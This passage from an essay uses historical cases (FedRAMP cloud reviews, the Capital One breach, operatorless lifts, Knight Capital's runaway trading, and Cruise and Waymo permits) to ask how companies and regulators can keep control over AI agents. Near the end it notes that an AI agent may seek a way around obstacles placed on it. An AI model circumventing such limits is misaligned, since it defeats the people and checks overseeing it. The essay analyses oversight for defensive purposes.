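An invented example shows why it matters whether review comes before installation. Suppose a product is worth $200,000 to an agency but is expected to cause $500,000 of harm. Reviewers should reject it. But if the agency has already installed it and removal would cost $1 million, rejection avoids $500,000 of harm at a cost of $1.2 million, including the product's lost value. Reviewers who weigh these costs will now let it stay, although it is no safer. A company puts its own reviewers in the same position when it lets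 an agent work on live systems before a slow security review is finished.

FedRAMP has since become much faster. By July 2025 it had authorised 114 services in that fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total, according to GSA (2025), the agency that runs it. GSA attributes the increase to reform. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP has only about two dozen employees left, and former staff told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp. The number of authorisations doesn't show whether reviews are faster because of better methods or less checking.

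Even a thorough certificate covers only the provider's share of the work. The provider protects its buildings, machines and basic software, while the customer decides who may see its data and how to set its firewalls. Exactly how these duties are split depends on the service. Customers also have to keep checking the provider. In 2026 GAO warned that agencies without good continuous monitoring might not promptly notice unauthorised access. A company that buys an AI agent has similar duties.

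### Capital One

Capital One, a large US bank, was an early adopter of cloud computing in a heavily regulated industry. Celent, a research firm that advises banks, was "nothing less than astonished" that the bank went from newcomer in 2014 to full commitment in 2015, because most banks were holding back over security. Rob Alexander, Capital One's chief information officer, said at a 2015 conference run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that the bank could operate more securely on AWS than in its own data centres, though Fortune (2015) noted that speakers there are expected to praise the host. Amazon (2016) then cited Capital One as an example when it announced that cloud had become "the new normal even for the most highly regulated, data-sensitive organizations". An early adopter in a cautious industry helps a seller because other companies can no longer say that nobody like them has done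 it.

In November 2018 Bernard Golden, who ran Capital One's cloud strategy, said the bank started using a service only "when we are sure we can meet security and other commitments", CIO Dive reports. Months later someone got through a misconfigured firewall and reached the data of 106 million people. Capital One and Amazon both said this type of weakness wasn't specific to the cloud, but Fortune (2019) reports that some experts also blamed AWS's technical setup.

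In August 2020 Capital One's regulator, the OCC, fined it $80 million, or about 75 cents for each person affected by its data breach. According to the OCC (2020), the bank had failed to set up an effective way of assessing risk before it moved important systems to the cloud, and had then been slow to correct the problem. Associated Press' *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) adds that the bank's internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses. The bank had stated a condition for using the cloud, but the checks behind it didn't work. An outsider who had heard only Golden's description would have thought the bank was adopting the cloud carefully.

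Capital One stayed in the cloud after the breach. It closed its data centres in 2020, as it had already planned, according to SiliconANGLE's *Capital One closes all data centers, relies on AWS on-demand infrastructure* (2020). In a statement of its 2025 results, Capital One still called itself the only major US bank to have moved entirely to the public cloud.

Regulators changed how the bank used the cloud instead. Under the OCC's order, a compliance committee had to report every quarter on what the bank had fixed. American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach* reports that the OCC lifted the order once it judged the bank sound enough. The Federal Reserve (2023) ended a separate order after almost three years. These orders worked as conditions because they lasted until the regulators were satisfied, however long that took. But the regulators issued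 them five years after the move to the cloud and a year after the breach.

Most other banks kept some systems on their own machines. That may be a lasting effect of caution, though old software that is hard to move would have the same result.

Some early fears about the cloud have faded. Michael Pearl of the consultancy PwC argued in 2010 that companies' own data centres suffered breaches all the time, and that a cloud provider had more reason to be good at security. Most buyers now seem to agree. But the fear of a large breach came true at Capital One and in the US government. In 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a FedRAMP-authorised service that is cheaper than GCC High, and stole senior officials' emails.

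Being tied to a cloud provider was once a worry for individual customers, but it has become a shared risk too. In 2009, IDC's respondents feared that they couldn't easily bring their work back in-house. The Justice Department had that problem with GCC High, and so many agencies shared the service that the government as a whole could hardly refuse it. A weakness at one provider can also expose many customers at once. Each customer may have chosen sensibly and still added to a risk that none of them was responsible for.

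### Driverless lifts

Engineers began developing operatorless lifts in the 1890s, first for private houses and then for small apartment buildings, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. The historian Lee Gray says in an NPR broadcast carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) that people walked in, saw nobody at the controls and walked straight out.

Operators kept their jobs partly because of fear, but also because a machine that served a small apartment building couldn't necessarily handle the crowds in an office tower. The lift manufacturer Otis finished one of the first automatic systems for directing lift traffic only in 1925. In the same history, Gray describes how the advertising campaign that followed presented the system as a symbol of the modern era.

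In 1945, New York's lift operators went on strike. About 1.5 million office workers couldn't get to work, according to the longer transcript at WLRN (2015), and the city lost $100 million in taxes. A strike shows the owners of tall buildings what they can lose by depending on operators, but it doesn't make driverless lifts any safer.

The doors had become safer long before that. Passengers used to jump into a lift as the operator shut the door, and the operator couldn't always stop in time if somebody fell. According to NPR, manufacturers added door bumpers and automatic stopping before they removed the operator. If that order is right, much of the refusal continued after the danger had passed, and it ended for a reason that had little to do with safety. Caution can also fail by keeping out a machine that is already safer than the person it would replace.

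Lift operators had no power to stop automation. In 1953 a Chicago union of 4,000 operators and starters campaigned against automatic lifts, according to a newspaper clipping collected by Pessimists Archive. The union could only plead with people in the city's office and apartment buildings, and manufacturers said Chicago already led the country in fully automatic office lifts.

Lifts kept their safety features after the operators had gone. The features cost little once installed, didn't slow anyone down much and needed nobody's attention. Lifts also got a telephone for calling help, which Waymo, the driverless-car company, credits with making passengers more comfortable. Waymo has an interest in comparing its cars to lifts, but the telephone is a useful example because it lets passengers call for help when the machine fails and no operator is there.

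Like a lift operator, a person who approves an agent's actions costs money every day, and a company can easily calculate what it would save by removing that person. A limit built into the payment system is more like the bumper on a lift door, since removing it saves no daily wage.

### Automated trading

Automated trading met much less resistance. A firm whose computer reacts a moment sooner gets the better price, so a trader who insisted on approving every order would keep losing money. Any effective restraint had to work as fast as the computers and apply to competitors as well.

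The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, adopted such a restraint in 2010 with its market access rule, which took effect in 2011. Brokers who can send orders to the market must have controls against orders that are mistaken, duplicated or over preset credit and capital limits, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The rule doesn't require anyone to approve trades individually.

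On 1 August 2012 a faulty software update made the broker Knight Capital's trading system send out orders with no working limits to stop it. In 45 minutes Knight sent the market four million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). When it stopped, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, in 74 others. Getting out of these positions cost over $460 million, according to Courthouse News's report on the SEC's order.

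Knight's staff had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened. A Knight system sent them 97 automated emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them, Advisor.ca reports. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, so ignoring them was less careless than it sounds. Once trading began, people couldn't have approved each order, because the system sent nearly 1,500 a second. A person approving one order a second would have needed 46 days of nonstop work.

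Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight also had a tool that monitored its risk, but hadn't connected it to the system that sent orders, so nothing stopped automatically when the firm passed its own limits. Bought and sold positions together came to about $6.65 billion, or $148 million for each minute. If they built up evenly, a connected tool with a $500 million limit would have stopped the orders in under four minutes. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost roughly $35 million instead of $460 million.

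The market access rule had been in force for about a year by then, and Knight had broken it. The SEC first enforced the rule in October 2013, when Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's loss from the accident, so the loss was probably the larger warning to other brokers. But the loss alone would have left each broker to decide how much to learn from it. The rule made limits compulsory for all of them, and still does, so a broker can't switch them off to keep up with a faster rival.

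*Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises such companies, also mentions controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a gateway that stops the agent after an unusual number of refunds. As at Knight, the company would have to connect the gateway to the payments, because a dashboard warning alone would do little to stop the money leaving.

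### Driverless cars

Driverless cars in California need permits, which the state can suspend. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may run cars without drivers, and another agency decides whether it may carry paying passengers.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, had both permissions in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

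Waymo kept its permits and grew. It completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, so ride counts understate how much they drive themselves. By then the service covered 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

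In the terms used for AI agents, California's permits set a condition, because they made autonomy depend on how each company behaved. The state withdrew one company's permission after an accident and let Waymo continue. A general ban or delay could not have treated the two differently. Waymo's growth shows that the state has found no reason to stop its cars, but it doesn't prove that they are safe.

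Narayanan and Kapoor use the same two companies to argue that the market rewards care. The suspension of Cruise's permit weakens that argument somewhat. Passengers might have left Cruise anyway, but the state acted first, and it punished the company for what it had said as well as for the crash. If nobody has the authority to demand the facts, a careless company can keep its customers by not disclosing them.

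Waymo also limits its own service at first and expands it in stages. In Dallas it served nearly 150,000 people from an interest list before opening to everyone on 4 August 2026, about six months after it began. It tests on freeways without passengers before it offers freeway rides, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The first stage was much shorter in Tampa and San Diego, where public rides began at the start of September and were open to anyone by 14 October. Experience elsewhere may have justified the shorter stage, but a company would also shorten it if it had stopped learning much from it and wanted the customers. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know what Waymo required of the cars before it moved to the next stage.

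### Whether anyone could withdraw permission

Being able to refuse a technology at the start gave people little lasting control by itself. Passengers, building owners and IT managers all had that power, and nearly all of them gave it up. Control lasted better where someone outside the company could later withdraw permission, as California did with driverless cars, with immediate results.

But FedRAMP's formal power to refuse GCC High wasn't enough. It had even ended the review, but by then refusal would have disrupted agencies that had done nothing wrong. San Francisco could lose Cruise much more easily, because people could still take a taxi, a bus or a Waymo. The OCC was somewhere in between. It could fine Capital One and supervise its repairs, but ordering the bank off the cloud would have been drastic when it was about to close its last data centres. An authority that wants to be able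 to refuse a product therefore has to consider what people would use instead.

The authority also has to find out about the harm. A robotaxi accident happens on a public street, with witnesses, but the reviewers of the cloud service GCC High spent years asking for a diagram. AI agents are more like the cloud service, since most of what they do happens inside a company's own systems, and the company usually decides who hears about it.

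The lift and the market access rule suggest another way to keep control, by building it into the machine, as Replit did when it separated its databases. The trading limits combine both methods, because software enforces them on every order and a regulator punishes brokers who leave them out. The combination is useful because the regulator's rule didn't help at Knight while the software was missing, and brokers who are free to remove the software will do so after a bad quarter.

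By these standards, most company caution about AI agents is easy to reverse. A retailer that requires approval for refunds can drop the requirement tomorrow, and it holds no official permission that an authority could withdraw. The restraint would be harder to drop if it were part of the product, as AWS's block on deletions is, or if an insurer, a large customer or a regulator could insist on it. Capital One's regulators are the nearest existing model because they already supervise how banks manage technology risks. A bank that lets agents move money therefore has to answer to a regulator, while a retailer with the same agent mostly doesn't.

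### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

A cloud server doesn't choose its actions. Capital One's misconfigured firewall would have kept making the same mistake until somebody changed the setting. If a FedRAMP reviewer asks where a service encrypts data, the answer stays true until the provider changes the service. An AI agent, however, may look for a way around an obstacle. No diagram can show everything it might try, so its certificate has to rest on tests of its behaviour and on external limits.

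Building owners in 1945 had decades of experience with lifts that had stayed much the same, but AI agents are changing quickly. At the pace METR has measured, the tasks that agents can complete would become about 2.6 times as long during a six-month trial like Waymo's in Dallas, so by the end of a careful trial, the agent on sale could be different from the one the company had tested. Driverless cars are a better match because their software changes too, but it still only drives, whereas a new version of an agent may be able to do kinds of work that nobody thought to test.

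Limits on trades and refunds are easy to write because shares and dollars are easy to count. An email that reveals a password looks much like any other email, and there is no running total of the damage as it grows. The market access rule is therefore a good model for agents that spend money but a poor one for agents that handle secrets.

Agents also spread without new hardware. Bloomberg's estimates, relayed in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), imply that Waymo had around 3,600 cars in September 2026, after years of work. Meta's Muse reached millions of people within weeks. A state can count and stop the cars on its streets, but nobody has a list of the agents, and some run on software that anyone can copy.

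But this difference is easy to overstate. Cloud customers didn't have to buy machines either, yet the share of EU enterprises paying for cloud services took 11 years to rise from 18% to 53%. Companies had old systems to move and staff who didn't know how to move them. Many of the obstacles to adopting agents today are similar, and they may slow adoption at ordinary companies even if nothing slows it among individuals.

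Software can also make control easier. A lift manufacturer had to fit safer doors one building at a time, but a vendor that runs an agent on its own servers can tighten the agent's limits for every customer on the same day. It can loosen them just as quickly, which is a reason to give someone other than the vendor a say in them.
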